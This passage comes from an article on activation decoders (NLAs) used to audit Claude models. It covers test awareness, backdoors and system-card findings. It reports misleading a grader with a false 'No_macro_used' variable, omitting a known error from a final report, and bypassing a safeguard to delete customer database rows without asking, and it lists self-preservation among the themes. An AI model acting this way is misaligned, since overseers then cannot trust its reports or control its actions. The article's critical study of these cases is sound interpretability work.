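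The 5% cut-off is also rather loose. It rests on the 2 transcripts out of 50 from ordinary use, and with so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation slightly above 5% may therefore not differ from ordinary use.

It is also unclear which model recognizes the test. "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness, but the verbalizer is a copy of Opus and presumably also knows SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming problems. It could therefore recognize the format from what the activation conveys about the text. Rewriting the test to be more realistic doesn't rule this out, because it makes the test harder for both models to recognize. Steering is a better check, since it can change the activations without changing the prompt. However, the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The result shows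 that the NLA can detect a "this is a test" direction when one is present, which counts in its favour, but not that the direction was present before the researchers added it.

Asking the model afterwards is simpler, but it depends on an honest answer, and a model can recognize more when prompted than it did at the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results from the UK AI Security Institute in which Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of runs of one evaluation, but picked out the real transcript 95% of the time when shown pairs of real and imitation ones. The institute considers it unclear whether models can act on a suspicion they never put into words, but it sees some evidence that they can, so it does not assume that good behaviour in its tests will carry over to ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that linear probes might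 also detect unspoken suspicion, without using a second language model that could recognize the test on its own.

### What may not go into words

A decoder can find only information that it can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in activations is "unverbalizable", meaning that it is in a form the model cannot put into language. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. The model may be unable to describe the trigger, even when techniques that analyse its mechanisms can detect it. A decoder copied from that model could also be unable to describe it.

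A model can learn a distinction in training for which English has no word. The made-up country Veloria, whose name the decoders had never seen, was a milder version of this problem. A description could still refer to such a distinction indirectly, by listing texts where it occurs, but the reader would have to work out what the texts have in common.

How much this limits decoders is an open question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that it doesn't appear to have been a barrier in their audits so far, but this is weak reassurance because an auditor would normally not notice what a description left out. The reconstruction scores don't settle the question either. The team's NLAs leave 20% to 40% of the variance in the activations unexplained, which could be information that is hard to put into words or detail that didn't fit into 500 tokens.

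A researcher who suspects that the activations encode a specific property, and who has labelled examples, can check by training a linear probe on the same activations, though the probe can miss information stored in a nonlinear form. If the probe detects the property in new examples and the decoder's output never mentions it, the activations contain the information and the decoder's output omits it.

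### Decoders in system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and the safety tests they ran. In a card from early 2026, Anthropic listed activation oracles among the interpretability methods it was experimenting with, and it has since used NLAs regularly.

The most convincing case from this work involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on a conversation in which the model replied in Russian. The descriptions portrayed the user as a native Russian speaker long before the reply, and before the user mentioned vodka, the first obvious clue. The model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to the right language well in advance and hardly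 ever to other foreign ones. The researchers guessed that the training data included prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This confirmed the hypothesis independently, so the discovery does not depend on the accuracy of any single description.

Other cases have less outside support. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. According to the NLA's descriptions, the variable was meant to mislead whoever graded the task. A careful reader of the script could have caught the false claim without an NLA. The descriptions add a motive, which nothing in the script confirms.

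For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic used NLAs on a larger scale, as it had for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. An investigator built on Claude read transcripts that other monitoring had flagged as concerning, together with NLA descriptions of the activations, mostly from an early version of the model. Its task was to find places where the descriptions contradicted the model's stated reasoning or went beyond it. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the result. The six most common themes were:

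- treating the task as something a grader will score;
- knowing that an action is destructive or goes beyond the request;
- regarding the user or the scenario as manipulative;
- knowing that a stated fact is invented;
- treating notes to a future session as self-preservation;
- assuming that the user had approved a destructive action.

The list is useful for deciding what to examine next, but it does not show how common any of these states are. The transcripts had already raised concern, and the investigator was looking for discrepancies, so it would have found some in any case. A comparison with ordinary transcripts would show which themes are specific to the concerning ones. The verbalizer, the investigator and the model that grouped the findings are all Claude models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

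In one example, Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that it would count one receipt twice. It said in its visible reasoning that it would mention the overlap, but it didn't do so in its final report. At the tokens where it reasoned about this, the NLA's descriptions included "the grader likely won't care", although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned a grader. Anyone can check the omission against the transcript. A thought about a grader plausibly explains it, but a verbalizer copied from a model trained on many graded tasks might add a grader on its own.

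The case of the assumed approval is harder still to interpret. Opus 5 tried to delete rows from a database that customers depended on, and a safeguard blocked the command. The model considered handing the task back to the user, then used a workaround without asking. Just before it acted, the NLA's descriptions indicated that the user had already approved, which was false. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model mistakenly believed it had permission. But NLA descriptions also often contain invented details about the conversation, and an invented approval would look the same. A real belief should affect what the model does, so researchers could edit the description to state that the user had refused, convert the change into a steering vector as they did with the rhyme, and see whether the model still went ahead with the deletion. That vector might stop the deletion whatever the model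 had believed, so they would also need to try it on runs where the descriptions mention no approval.
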